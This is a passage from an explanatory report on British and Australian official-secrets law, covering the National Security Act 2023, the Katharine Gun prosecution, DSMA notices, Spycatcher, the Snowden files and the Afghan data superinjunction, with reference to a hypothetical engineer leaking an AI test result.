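A reporter for a British newspaper would rarely meet the foreign power condition, but a reporter for a foreign state broadcaster is more likely to. In 2022 the Campaign for Freedom of Information and Article 19, which campaign for open government and free expression, warned that a journalist paid by a friendly government's broadcaster could face life imprisonment for a report, while a journalist at a British news organisation could not commit that offence by publishing the same report. Turvill (2022) reported their example in *National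 Security Bill threatens to 'criminalise' public interest journalism and whistleblowing*, along with objections from *The Guardian* and the News Media Association, which represents publishers.

The government then amended the bill so that foreign funding counts only if the foreign power provided it for the conduct in question. A general salary or grant should therefore not be enough. The amendment weakens the example, but it could still apply, because a broadcaster's managers might commission the particular story, and the condition also covers work done in collaboration with a foreign power.

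Section 3 may be a greater concern for domestic reporters. It criminalises conduct likely to materially help a foreign intelligence service with activities in the UK, or with activities abroad that harm UK interests, if the person ought reasonably to have known this from what they knew. The offence carries up to fourteen years in prison and requires neither a foreign sponsor nor a prejudicial purpose. Publishing a detailed account of how a secret AI system fails could conceivably fall under it. The government narrowed the offence during the bill's passage by replacing "reasonably possibly may" with "likely to", and no reporter appears to have been charged under it.

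The Home Office responded to the press in a factsheet, *Journalistic freedoms*. It argued that genuine journalists and whistleblowers would not meet the elements of the espionage offences, so they did not need a public interest defence. It added that such a defence would imply that spying could be in the public interest, that foreign agents could exploit it, and that prosecutors might have to reveal sensitive evidence to disprove a false claim. It also refused to exempt journalists from the foreign power condition, because spies could then pose as journalists.

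*The Guardian* had already objected, in its 2022 submission on the bill, that without such a defence prosecutors and a minister would decide whether to prosecute. The main safeguards were the Attorney General's consent and guidance for prosecutors, which has no statutory force and which prosecutors can rewrite. According to Kultura Press' *National Security Act 2023* (2023), Harry Cole of *The Sun* wrote that a Home Office official had joked that Cole should go to jail for one of his scoops.

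The government makes a fair point about spies posing as journalists. But its main argument amounts to a prediction about how prosecutors will interpret broad wording, and they have interpreted such wording badly before. In 1977 police arrested the journalists Crispin Aubrey and Duncan Campbell, and prosecutors charged them under the espionage section of the 1911 Act. Campbell had written about the interception of communications. The prosecution abandoned the espionage charges at trial, and the judge gave both men conditional discharges for lesser offences.

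### How prosecutors used the 2023 Act in 2026

Charges announced in autumn 2026 fit the government's account of the Act's purpose. In September the Crown Prosecution Service accused Joshua Cammidge of helping a group controlled by Russian military intelligence and of preparing an act of sabotage (*Man charged with assisting GRU Volunteer Corps*). In October police charged Teddy Young, a serving member of the Royal Navy, with obtaining or keeping protected information for the benefit of an unnamed foreign power and with preparing to disclose it, according to ABC News' *Royal Navy member to appear in court on spying charges* (2026). Both cases were still before the courts, and neither involved a leak to the press.

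The Act also makes it a crime to enter or inspect a *prohibited place*, such as a defence site, without authority. This offence has no foreign power condition, so it can apply to people who are not suspected agents. In 2025 two activists blocked the entrance to an arms factory in Edinburgh by locking themselves to a van. Police arrested them for breach of the peace, then charged them under the 2023 Act, and each was fined £250, according to the Scottish Activist Legal Project's *National Security Act 2023 Guide* (2026).

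Ministers can designate further prohibited places because of the information or technology they contain, so a data centre used by a national AI program could become one. A reporter who photographed the building, knowing that this was unauthorised, could then commit a minor offence, because photographing a prohibited place counts as inspecting it.

### The case for a public interest defence

In 2015 the government asked the Law Commission to review the secrecy laws. The commission's provisional proposals of 2017 ruled out a public interest defence, and the Campaign for Freedom of Information and Article 19 called the combined effect of the proposals highly oppressive. In its final report of September 2020, the commission changed its position and recommended that anyone charged under the 1989 Act, including a journalist, should be not guilty if the disclosure was in the public interest.

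The proposed test would require both the subject of a disclosure and the way the person made it to be in the public interest, as Dearden reported in *Public interest defence must be created for leakers violating Official Secrets Act*. A person who published a whole archive to expose one abuse might meet the first requirement but fail the second. The commissioners left parliament to decide which factors define the public interest.

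The Law Commission combined the defence with proposals that favoured prosecutors. *Protection of official data*, a summary of its 33 recommendations, also proposed an independent commissioner to investigate concerns about wrongdoing. Under the proposals, prosecutors of public servants would no longer have to prove damage. They would instead have to prove a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that the disclosure would cause damage. The summary also recommended that Parliament consider longer maximum sentences for the most serious leaks. The Commission wanted the law to remove unjustifiable barriers to prosecution and still comply with human rights.

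The engineer would probably benefit from this exchange, since the damage test may not protect her anyway and a public interest defence would let her tell the jury about the danger itself. She could still be convicted, and might then face a longer sentence. An official who leaked something harmless but of little public importance would be worse off under the reform.

The government adopted many of the recommendations on espionage but did not reform the 1989 Act. It gave two main reasons in the factsheet. The first was that the 1989 Act was complex, and reforming it would delay powers that the police and intelligence agencies urgently needed. The second was that the commissioners had proposed the defence as part of a wider reform, so the government would not add it on its own. Both reasons concern timing more than the merits of the defence, and the first became much weaker once the 2023 Act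 was in place.

In April 2026 the 1989 Act still contained no public interest defence, and ministers do not appear to have proposed one since. In October the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened a consultation, *Whistleblowing* (2026), on the general framework for whistleblowers and on paying people who report economic crimes. That framework mainly protects workers against dismissal and mistreatment by employers. It does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so better employment rights alone would not help someone who had broken the 1989 Act.

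### How leak prosecutions end

Prosecutions under the 1989 Act are rare. *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, a House of Commons Library briefing available in 2021, put them at fewer than one a year. Oxford University Press describes how several of the best-known cases against sources ended.

| Accused | What they disclosed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hayden, Royal Navy | Information for *The Sun* about a possible Iraqi anthrax attack, for money | Pleaded guilty; one year in prison (1998) |
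| David Shayler, MI5 | Documents for *The Mail on Sunday* | Six months (2002) |
| Katharine Gun, translator at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | A US request for help with spying on diplomats | Prosecutors offered no evidence (2004) |
| David Keogh, civil servant, and Leo O'Connor, MP's researcher | A memo of a conversation between Tony Blair and George W. Bush | Six months and three months (2007) |
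| Thomas Lund-Lack, Metropolitan Police | Documents on the threat from al-Qaeda | Eight months for misconduct in public office; prosecutors dropped the secrets charge (2007) |
| Derek Pasquill, Foreign Office | Documents on the transfer of terrorist suspects and on talks with Islamic radicals | Prosecutors dropped the charges before trial (2008) |

None of these sentences exceeded a year, while Reality Winner received more than five years in the United States for leaking a single document. UK prosecutors are not always limited to the two-year maximum. Lund-Lack, for example, was convicted of a common law offence that then had no fixed maximum sentence.

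Pasquill's case suggests that the requirement to prove damage has some value in practice. Internal papers later showed that senior officials had privately admitted that some of his leaks had helped start a constructive debate and had not harmed British interests. The engineer might benefit in the same way if her colleagues had written that the public ought to know about the test. But she could not count on this. Keogh's jury found his disclosure damaging after a trial held largely in secret.

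Journalists have fared better than their sources. Courts jailed reporters under the 1911 Act in 1916 and 1932, but prosecutors have not won a case against a journalist under official secrets law for decades. They charged Tony Geraghty in connection with a 1998 book on intelligence work in Northern Ireland, but dropped the charge about a year later. Lord Woolf, then the most senior judge in England and Wales, said during Shayler's appeal that only exceptional circumstances would justify prosecuting the media for encouraging an intelligence officer to leak.

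Police have still raided homes, made arrests and issued warnings. In 2019 *The Mail on Sunday* published leaked memos in which the British ambassador in Washington called President Trump "inept". Neil Basu, a senior Metropolitan Police officer, correctly warned editors that publishing more could be a crime with no public interest defence. After an outcry he said he had no intention of preventing editors from publishing stories in the public interest, and nobody was prosecuted over the leak.

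## Why did the prosecution of Katharine Gun collapse?

Katharine Gun admitted leaking a secret document, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 gave her no public interest defence. Prosecutors still dropped her case in February 2004, at its first hearing in the Crown Court. The government told Parliament the next day that the prosecutors could not disprove a defence of necessity. Many MPs did not believe this was the whole reason, and in 2019 the former head of the prosecution service gave a different reason.

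### From the Koza memo to the Old Bailey

In early 2003 the United States and Britain wanted the United Nations Security Council to pass a second resolution on Iraq before they invaded, but six members had not agreed to support it. On 31 January Frank Koza, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), sent an email asking for help in spying on them. Just Security's *Iraq ‘Dirty Tricks’ Tale Gets Star Treatment, But Big Questions Remain* describes the "surge" of surveillance he announced against Angola, Bulgaria, Cameroon, Chile and Guinea, with an extra focus on Pakistan. According to In These Times' *Spies Like Us*, he wanted to know how the delegations planned to vote, what negotiating positions they were considering and whom they depended on.

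Gun, then 28, had worked for about two years as a Mandarin translator at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. She was one of several people there who received the email. She later wrote for Declassified UK that its purpose was to strong-arm the six states into supporting an invasion, which she considered illegal and immoral. She took a printed copy home, thought about it over the weekend and gave it to a friend who knew journalists.

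The memo reached *The Observer*, a Sunday newspaper whose editorials, as Democracy Now! pointed out, supported the invasion. Three former intelligence officers told the paper's reporters that the language and content looked authentic. Gun heard nothing more until she saw the memo on the front page on 2 March. GCHQ began a leak investigation at once. She could not bear to watch investigators question her colleagues, so she confessed, and police arrested her on 5 March. GCHQ dismissed her in June.

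Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, consented to Gun's prosecution on 13 November, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament. Prosecutors charged her the same day under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, which requires no proof of damage when the accused works in intelligence.

Gun spent less than half an hour in the dock on 25 February 2004. She pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutor, Mark Ellison, offered no evidence. *Whistleblower walks free after charge is dropped* (Raif and Clarke, 2004) reports that he refused to say why, although Gun's barrister, Ben Emmerson, kept pressing him. The judge asked whether he could make any inquiry, and Ellison replied that the judge could only make an order for the defence's costs. The judge formally recorded a verdict of not guilty.

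### The defence of necessity

In *R v Shayler* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that the common law excuse of necessity applied to the 1989 Act. Liberty, the human rights group supporting Shayler, said it was "delighted" with that part of the ruling, according to The Independent. The House of Lords later left the excuse open in Shayler's case. Liberty's lawyers went on to prepare Gun's defence.

Goldsmith set out the elements in a written answer in March 2004, which Hansard records:

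- There is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- The danger threatens the accused or someone for whom she regards herself as responsible.
- She does no more than is reasonably necessary to avoid the harm.
- The harm she causes is not out of proportion to the harm she avoids.

"Responsible" has a broad meaning here. The Court of Appeal gave the example of a person who must either break the law or let a bomb go off in a building. She is responsible for the people inside, even if she has never met them, because the choice is hers. But it must be possible to describe the victims by reference to a particular threatened act.

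Shayler failed on this point because he complained about MI5's past conduct and could not identify any coming event. The judges contrasted a kidnapped spy whose captors will murder his child unless he reveals a secret with a disillusioned agent who says that someone might suffer somewhere in the future. They put Shayler in the second position.

Gun could point to a war that began less than seven weeks after Koza's email. When prosecutors charged her, she said her disclosure could have helped prevent "widescale death and casualties" among Iraqi civilians and British forces in an illegal war. The danger was therefore specific, and she could describe the likely victims.

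Other parts of her defence were weaker. Leaking a memo about bugging diplomats could save lives only indirectly, by losing the two governments votes and so making an invasion harder to justify. Prosecutors could also have argued that she had a lawful alternative, because intelligence staff with worries about their work could consult a *staff counsellor*, a senior official outside their own service. Gun did not consult one, and later said she had not thought doing so would have any practical effect.

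The legality of the war mattered because a jury would be less likely to excuse a translator for obstructing a lawful military operation. On 24 February her lawyers asked prosecutors for diplomatic communications and some of the government's legal advice.

Once the accused has raised enough evidence of necessity for a jury to consider, prosecutors must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), so Gun's confession did not settle the case. The prosecutors' decision to drop it was still surprising, because in 2001 the Court of Appeal had seen "no insuperable difficulty" in disproving such a defence and could not envisage circumstances in which it would apply to a secrets charge.

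### The government's explanation

The argument about what happened depends heavily on the order of events in February 2004:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early February | Prosecuting barristers begin to doubt the case, and Goldsmith learns of this by about the second week |
| 14 February | Goldsmith discusses the case by telephone with Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, who is responsible for GCHQ |
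| 20 February | *The Guardian* reports that prosecutors will drop the case |
| 24 February | Gun's lawyers send their request for documents; Goldsmith and Straw meet; prosecutors tell her lawyers that the case is over |
| 25 February | Prosecutors offer no evidence |

On 26 February Goldsmith made a statement in the House of Lords, and his deputy, Harriet Harman, repeated it in the Commons. Hansard records her reading out an explanation from Ken Macdonald, then Director of Public Prosecutions. Macdonald said there had been a clear breach of section 1 on the face of it, but prosecutors could not disprove necessity "within the current statutory framework" on the facts of the case. He said they had decided this before the defence asked for documents, and that Goldsmith's advice on the war had nothing to do with it. Harman added that prosecutors had not acted in anticipation of such a request.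 Straw said in a written answer, also in Hansard, that he took no part in the decision.

The *Guardian* report gives this account some support, because it shows the decision was at least close four days before the request arrived. But the account does not explain what had changed since November. Harman confirmed that prosecutors had expected a necessity defence from the outset, and Gun had already given her reasons in interviews. Lord Mackay, a former Lord Chancellor, pressed Goldsmith on this, but Goldsmith said only that barristers had reviewed further material gathered during the investigation.

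Neither minister would identify the obstacle in the "statutory framework". It may have been the rule that bars most British courts from hearing evidence obtained by intercepting communications, but this is a guess. Denzil Davies, a Labour MP, asked whether the failure to disprove the defence of necessity meant that the government could not disprove the claim that the war was illegal. Harman said it did not, because the defence could rest on many issues.

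Goldsmith's position made the account harder to accept. He had advised the government that the war was lawful and consented to the prosecution, and prosecutors consulted him before they abandoned it. He did not use his separate power to halt the case. Harman explained in another answer in Hansard that an Attorney General would not normally use that power when the problem was a lack of evidence.

### Did ministers fear disclosure of the war advice?

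Many people suspected that the government wanted to keep its legal advice out of court. Goldsmith had at first doubted that an invasion would be lawful without a second resolution. He changed his mind after talks with American government lawyers in February 2003. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a Foreign Office lawyer, had resigned because she disagreed that the war was justified, and she confirmed this publicly the day after Gun's hearing.

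Douglas Hogg, a Conservative MP who had opposed the war, told Harman he suspected ministers held documents showing the war was unlawful and had dropped the case to avoid producing them. Colin Challen, a Labour MP, wondered whether ministers feared a jury would refuse to convict, as Ponting's had. Harman rejected both suggestions. The UK Parliament's *Prosecution Of Katharine Gun* (2004), a motion proposed by Robert Marshall-Andrews on 1 March, noted that the case had ended just as the defence asked for documents, and called the official reasons inadequate. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Drops Case Against Translator* cited analysts who thought Prime Minister Tony Blair did not want a divisive trial before the next election.

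This theory fits the politics of the time. In January 2004 the Bush administration conceded that nobody could find the weapons that were the main reason for the invasion. But the theory does not explain why Goldsmith let the prosecution begin. His advice already existed in November 2003, and it was easy to foresee that Gun's lawyers would ask for it.

Gun's lawyers might not have obtained the government's legal advice on the war even if the case had gone ahead. The law normally keeps a lawyer's advice to a client confidential, even from a court. It was also unclear whether an English judge would let a jury consider the legality of the war. Prosecutors of anti-war protesters asked for a ruling on that question in the case that reached the Court of Appeal as *R v Jones* (2004). In 2006 the House of Lords held that waging aggressive war, although a crime in international law, was not a crime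 in English law.

### Macdonald's explanation in 2019

The film *Official Secrets* (2019) suggested that the case collapsed because a trial would have exposed Goldsmith's advice. Macdonald, by then a former Director of Public Prosecutions, gave his own explanation to *The Observer* that September. As quoted by The National, he said he had realised that Gun "could only get a fair trial" if prosecutors gave her lawyers material that would compromise national security.

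Prosecutors in England must disclose material that could help the accused or weaken their own case. A judge can let them withhold sensitive material, but if the trial would be unfair without it, they must either disclose it or drop the charge. Goldsmith told the Lords that prosecutors and GCHQ had fully discussed whether a closed hearing would solve the problem. A closed hearing would have kept the public out, but Gun's lawyers would still have seen the material.

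Macdonald's explanation fits more of the known facts than the other two. It accounts for the case failing despite a confession, doubts arising only after investigators had gathered more material, and ministers refusing to give details. It fits less well with Harman's denial in 2004 that the government had looked at the evidence, decided it did not want it in court and "pulled the plug". In his own statement at the time, Macdonald also spoke of failing to disprove a defence and did not mention a danger in disclosure. The two versions are compatible if prosecutors needed the same secret material to answer the necessity argument, but nobody has confirmed that they did.

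The material remains secret. Gavin Hood, who directed the film, was sceptical and called on the government to declassify it. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the material concerned GCHQ's methods, its work with the NSA or the war. It could have been both sensitive and embarrassing, in which case Macdonald and the sceptics would each be partly right.

The government has since said that secrets prosecutions are rare mainly because they would require disclosing sensitive evidence. A journalist involved in the Gun case called this "patent nonsense" in Index on Censorship (2022) and argued that most of these prosecutions fail because they should never have begun. In the China case that prosecutors dropped in 2025, the missing evidence was a witness statement that China had been a threat to national security at the time, according to Public Law for Everyone's *On China, the Official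 Secrets Act and ‘enemies’* (2025).

### What the leak achieved and what it cost

The leak caused an uproar in Britain and added to doubts at the Security Council. The United States and Britain gave up on a second resolution. Martin Bright, one of the reporters who broke the story, wrote in 2013 that exposure of the operation had reduced the chance of a UN mandate to almost nothing. But he was not a neutral judge, and France had also threatened to veto the resolution. The invasion began without a second resolution on 19 March 2003, seventeen days after the story was published.

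About a month passed between Gun's leak and the front-page story. Sinclair argues in *'Official Secrets'* that earlier publication could have stopped the war. This can't be tested, and both governments went to war without the votes they had sought. But the delay shows that Gun could not control when her warning was published once she had passed it on.

The leak did not lead to an official investigation of the spying. Three British inquiries examined decisions about the war, one of them for seven years, but none looked into the operation. When the Labour MP John McDonnell asked how MPs could find out the truth, Harman answered that the government acted within the law.

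Gun lost her career and waited almost a year between her arrest and the hearing, facing up to two years in prison. She had difficulty finding work afterwards and later moved to Turkey. In 2019 she said, "We felt like we never had our day in court."

The outcome also set no precedent for later whistleblowers. English courts follow the reasoned rulings of higher courts, and no judge ruled on whether necessity covered what Gun did. Her not guilty verdict followed automatically because the prosecution offered no evidence. Even an acquittal by a jury would not have bound another court. Harman told MPs that the government still did not accept Gun's defence, and Goldsmith promised only to consider whether the case had implications for the Act.

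The defence has since become harder to use. Crown Prosecution Service guidance cites a 2005 House of Lords ruling on duress, which the courts treat as essentially the same defence. Under that ruling, if the accused did not expect the harm to follow immediately or almost immediately, a court is likely to find that she could have taken a lawful step instead, such as going to the police. Gun leaked the memo weeks before the invasion, so she might fail that test today.

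The disclosure problem Macdonald described might help the engineer more than a necessity defence would, because a fair trial could require prosecutors to show her lawyers other secret files about the program. But before leaking, she could not know what those files contained, or whether officials would drop the case to keep them secret.

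## How are British editors kept from publishing secrets?

To keep a secret out of the news altogether, the British government has to act before publication. It can ask editors to hold back, under a voluntary system of *DSMA notices*, or ask a judge for an injunction, an order that makes publication punishable as contempt of court. Prosecuting the leaker can come too late. Prosecutors charged Katharine Gun months after *The Observer* had printed the memo she leaked.

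### The DSMA notices

A DSMA notice is a standing request to editors to seek advice before publishing certain defence and security information. Many journalists still call it a D-Notice, its older name. The system dates from 1912, and the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee now runs it. A senior Ministry of Defence official chairs the committee. Its membership list, *The Committee*, names five other officials and about twenty media representatives, including people from the BBC, Sky News, *The Times*, *The Daily Telegraph* and the technology site The Register. Officials cannot issue a notice without the media members' consent, according to the committee's *How the system works*.

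The DSMA Committee's *Standing notices* lists five. None of them mentions AI, but each could apply to part of a national AI program.

| Notice | Subject | Possible use in an AI program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military operations, plans and capabilities | Trials of a military AI system |
| 2 | Nuclear and other weapon systems | Capabilities and weaknesses of AI in a weapon |
| 3 | Methods of special forces, intelligence agencies and cyber units; encryption | AI for intelligence gathering or hacking |
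| 4 | Sensitive sites and critical national infrastructure | A secure data centre |
| 5 | Identities of people in sensitive posts, and their families | Names of staff |

If the engineer's program were military, her test result would probably fall under Notice 1, *Military Operations, Plans & Capabilities*, which covers "trials" and techniques. Notice 3 is the closest fit for an intelligence system. A purely civilian program would mostly fall outside all five notices. An editor could also argue that the notices do not cover a report that officials had hidden a danger from parliament, provided it left out technical details. In *About the system*, the committee welcomes public discussion of defence policy and overall strategy.

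The DSMA Committee can widen the notices. The stated purpose of Notice 1 now mentions cyber activity, which it did not in the committee's *DSMA Notices* (2020). In November 2024, after about four years of discussion, the members unanimously extended Notice 3 to counter-terrorism policing, according to the committee's *Incorporation of Counter Terrorism Policing into the DSMA Notice System* (2024). The committee could add AI in the same way.

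An editor who is unsure whether a story would harm national security contacts the committee's secretary or one of his two deputies, who take turns on duty. The adviser compares the story with the notices, consults government departments if necessary, and may suggest leaving out a detail, such as a name or a location. He can advise only on national security and cannot give rulings. The notices do not apply to information that is already widely available. If officials are worried about a particular subject, the secretary can email a confidential letter to all editors.

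An editor faces no penalty under the D-notice system for ignoring the advice of the D-notice committee's secretary. She can still be prosecuted for onward disclosure under section 5 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, even if she followed that advice. In 1967 Prime Minister Harold Wilson accused the *Daily Express* of breaching two D-notices by reporting that the government was scrutinising overseas cables. An official inquiry cleared the paper, Wilson rejected the finding, and the secretary resigned.

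### Who asks for advice?

The secretariat received 59 requests between April and October 2025, up from 40 in the previous period. It received 52 between October 2025 and April 2026.

| Topic | April–October 2025 | October 2025–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special forces | 16 | 6 |
| Intelligence agencies | 11 | 6 |
| Counter-terrorism | 2 | 6 |
| Current and recent military operations | 7 | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons and security | 1 | 3 |
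| Physical property and assets | 3 | 2 |
| Cyber | 0 | 0 |
| Military equipment | 0 | 0 |
| The notice system itself | 7 | 14 |
| Historical | 4 | 3 |
| Miscellaneous | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 59 | 52 |

Journalists made 40 of these 111 requests, or fewer than one a week. Government officials made 44, and members of the public made the rest. Nobody asked about cyber or military equipment, two of the topics closest to a military AI system. In the second period the secretariat also drafted, but did not issue, a supplementary notice on a subject that the committee has not made public.

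Supporters argue that the system prevents harm without censorship. The editor makes the final decision, and a short conversation may allow her to publish a story with one dangerous detail removed. According to a history published by the DSMA Committee, when press representatives agreed to an early expansion of the system, they insisted that officials ask papers to withhold news only when it was "really of a Secret nature".

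Critics argue that the system encourages editors to censor themselves. The government pays for the system, and after a review in 2015 it refused to appoint an independent chair. It thought such a chair might turn an advisory committee into an arbitration body, according to the DSMA Committee's *What were the recommendations of the DPBAC and DA-Notice Review?*. British governments traditionally decline to define national security, so the departments that the secretary consults have a lot of room to decide what is dangerous. Because the conversations are confidential, readers do not learn what an editor removed or why.

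The figures do not settle this argument, because forty requests from journalists in a year could mean that few of them find such stories, that they avoid the subject, or that they publish without asking. Editors may worry that asking for advice will alert the government to a story and give it time to seek an injunction. The committee promises confidentiality, but this has not always reassured them. *The Guardian* did not consult the secretary before its first stories about GCHQ in 2013, partly because its editor feared an injunction, though it consulted him later.

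### Spycatcher

The government usually relies on the law of confidence to stop the publication of a secret. Under this law, a judge can forbid people to publish information that they know someone disclosed in breach of a duty of secrecy. The first order normally lasts only until a full trial, but a news story may be worthless by then.

The best-known case concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoir of Peter Wright, a retired MI5 officer living in Australia. He alleged that MI5 had illegally burgled and bugged buildings in London, that some officers had plotted against Prime Minister Harold Wilson, and that a former head of the service had been a Soviet agent. In 1985 the British government sued in Australia to stop the book. *The Observer* and *The Guardian* reported some of the allegations in June 1986, and an English judge barred both papers from publishing anything more from Wright until a trial.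 English courts later held that other newspapers could also be in contempt of court if they knowingly undermined the order.

In July 1987 an American publisher released the book, which became a bestseller. The government did not try to stop travellers from bringing copies into Britain, but at the end of the month the House of Lords voted three to two to keep the temporary orders in force. For more than a year, British newspapers could not report the contents of a book that people in Britain could read.

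In October 1988, in *Attorney-General v Guardian Newspapers (No 2)*, the Lords refused to make the ban permanent. They held that Wright owed the government a lifelong duty of confidence, but that after worldwide publication there was no secret left to protect. *The Sunday Times* had printed an extract just before the American edition appeared, and the Lords made it give up the profits from that extract.

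In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights accepted, by fourteen votes to ten, the orders restraining the newspapers up to the end of July 1987. It held unanimously that keeping the orders in force after that, when publication had already taken place in the United States, violated Article 10. The judges did not forbid prior restraint, but they said it called for the most careful scrutiny because news is "a perishable commodity".

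The newspapers won, but only after more than two years under the orders. A delay that long could make the engineer's warning useless if the program deployed its system in the meantime. The Human Rights Act 1998 has since made temporary orders harder to obtain, because a judge must normally be satisfied that the government is likely to win at trial. That test is still much easier to meet than the one American officials face, since US courts almost never allow prior restraint.

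### The Guardian and the Snowden files

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large archive of classified files, many of them about GCHQ. *The Guardian* ran its first stories from its New York office but kept some of the files in London, where British officials could put pressure on the paper.

In 2013 Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary and one of the prime minister's closest official advisers, asked the *Guardian*'s editor, Alan Rusbridger, to stop reporting on the files leaked by Edward Snowden. Officials argued that foreign spies could steal the files from the newspaper's office, and later threatened to go to court. Rusbridger replied that other copies existed in the United States and Brazil, so the reporting would continue regardless. He chose to destroy the London copy rather than hand it over or risk an injunction. On 20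 July *Guardian* staff broke up the computers in the basement with drills and angle grinders while two GCHQ technicians watched.

The paper continued the work from New York and shared files on GCHQ with *The New York Times*. Rusbridger wrote in August that international news organisations could use "the most permissive legal environments". Destroying the computers may have made theft from the London office impossible, but it did not stop any stories. The authorities could still act against people travelling through Britain, and police at Heathrow soon detained David Miranda, who was carrying files for his partner, one of the reporters.

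*The Guardian* could move the work abroad because it had an American newsroom and a wealthy partner. A small British publisher may have neither. An English judge can also punish a company that has staff or money in England, even if it publishes elsewhere, so an independent foreign newspaper is harder to restrain than a British newspaper's overseas office.

### The Afghan superinjunction

Publication abroad is useful only if someone chooses to publish there. In a more recent case, English judges stopped the press from reporting a major government failure for more than 22 months.

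In February 2022 a Ministry of Defence official sent a trusted contact outside government a spreadsheet that appeared to list about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because of their work with British forces. It also contained hidden details of more than 18,500 other applications, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a parliamentary inquiry. The High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) gives the number of applicants as more than 33,000. The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook. Officials feared that the Taliban would use it to find and kill people. In 2024 judges estimated that the breach affected 80,000 to 100,000 people, including relatives, according to The Independent.

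Two media companies, Associated Newspapers and Global, learned of the story and agreed not to publish it after officials explained the danger. The government still went to court because it wanted an order it could serve quickly on any other outlet that obtained the story, according to the High Court's *MOD v Persons Unknown* (2025).

On 1 September 2023 Mr Justice Robin Knowles granted a *superinjunction*, which forbids people to reveal that the order exists, although the ministry had not originally asked for one. It bound everyone who knew of it. Ben Wallace, who had just left office as defence secretary when the order was granted, later told MPs that he had wanted a time-limited injunction and would not have backed a secret one, as Bancroft reported in *Secret gagging order should not have been used*.

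The order concealed both the leak and the government's response to it. In April 2024 ministers set up a secret scheme to bring some of the affected Afghans to Britain. By May the government had offered relocation to about 20,000 people, at a cost the High Court put at several billion pounds. Ministers did not inform the Commons Defence Committee. The ministry also improperly withheld information from Parliament and the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, according to Beyond the Vote's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), a summary of a Public Accounts Committee report. An MP could have raised the matter in the Commons under parliamentary privilege, but very few MPs knew about it. Voters did not know about it either when Britain held a general election in July 2024.

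### How the order ended

At first, journalists who knew about the super-injunction could not tell their editors why they were going to court, according to Press Gazette's *Afghan data breach super injunction deeply disturbing for press freedom*. In December 2023, Lewis Goodall of Global and Holly Bancroft of *The Independent* addressed the judge in person. Their companies formally challenged the order the next month, and five other media organisations eventually joined the challenge. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represented the media's interests at the most secret hearings, which the media's own lawyers could not attend.

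Mr Justice Chamberlain, who had taken over the case, warned in November 2023 that the superinjunction had created a "scrutiny vacuum", but he kept it in force because the ministry believed that publicity could lead the Taliban to the data. In spring 2024 he let the lawyers question the official in charge of the relocations. He then concluded that the superinjunction was probably protecting people whom Britain had offered to relocate, although there was a significant chance that it was endangering some of them. He thought it was probably harming the larger group who had no offer. In May 2024 he ordered it to end, but the ministry appealed, and the Court of Appeal restored it in July in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (2024).

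A minister in the new Labour government told the House of Lords that ministers felt "deeply uncomfortable" with the limits on the press and Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Afghanistan Debate* (2025). Ministers asked Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of defence intelligence, to reassess the risk. He concluded that the dataset was unlikely to add much to the danger because so much information was already available, and that merely appearing in it was unlikely to make someone a target. The ministry then applied to end the superinjunction, and Chamberlain lifted it on 15 July 2025. He noted that no news organisation had mentioned the leak while the order was in force.

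The order depended on the government's own assessment of the risk, and it ended only after the government commissioned a new assessment. Chamberlain left open whether judges had been right to give such assessments so much weight. An editor who wanted to publish the engineer's test result could find the government's assessment just as hard to challenge, because officials could explain the danger to the judge in a hearing closed to her lawyers. But the government would find it harder to justify a superinjunction over a hidden test than over a list of people whom the Taliban might kill.

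### What Parliament found

In November 2025 the Public Accounts Committee told the ministry to agree on how MPs and auditors would receive information in any similar case. By then the estimated cost of resettling the 7,355 people eligible under the secret scheme was about £850 million, but auditors had already said they had not received enough evidence to trust that figure.

The Defence Committee published *Shifting heaven and earth?* in July 2026. Its members called the leak "a foreseeable systemic failure", as Markson (2026) reported in *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*. According to AfghanEvac's summary, the committee thought a short period of secrecy might have been justified, but that the secrecy had lasted far too long. The MPs wanted future governments to treat the case as an exception. They also called for published principles on when the government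 may seek such an order, with regular reassessment of the risk, early outside challenge and minimum expectations for informing Parliament.

The MPs accepted that Rimmer's review fairly reflected the evidence he had received, but they did not treat it as conclusive about the risk, because they had also received evidence that the Taliban were still targeting Afghans associated with Britain. Tech Times' *UK MoD Afghan Data Breach* (2026) reports that academics have linked 49 deaths to the leak. The Defence Committee did not resolve whether the Taliban had used the dataset to find people.

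*Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others* (2026), a High Court order of 23 July, still bars anyone from publishing personal data from the file without the consent of the ministry or the person concerned. It does not prevent members of Parliament from disclosing anything in parliamentary proceedings.

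## Can Australian officials and journalists expose secrets lawfully?

Australian journalists who publish leaked secrets can face up to five years in prison, but unlike British journalists, they have a defence if they reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. Their sources have no equivalent defence. An official or contractor who passes on classified information can commit a crime even if the disclosure does no damage, and faces up to seven years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

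### Part 5.6 of the Criminal Code

Parliament enacted Australia's general secrecy offences in 2018, in a package of laws against espionage and foreign interference. They form Part 5.6 of the Criminal Code, the main federal criminal statute. The Parliamentary Library's *Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill 2026 [and related Bill]* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, gives a government count of 569 specific secrecy offences and 295 duties of non-disclosure that exist alongside the general offences. Between 1985 and late 2023, prosecutors brought cases under only 18 provisions.

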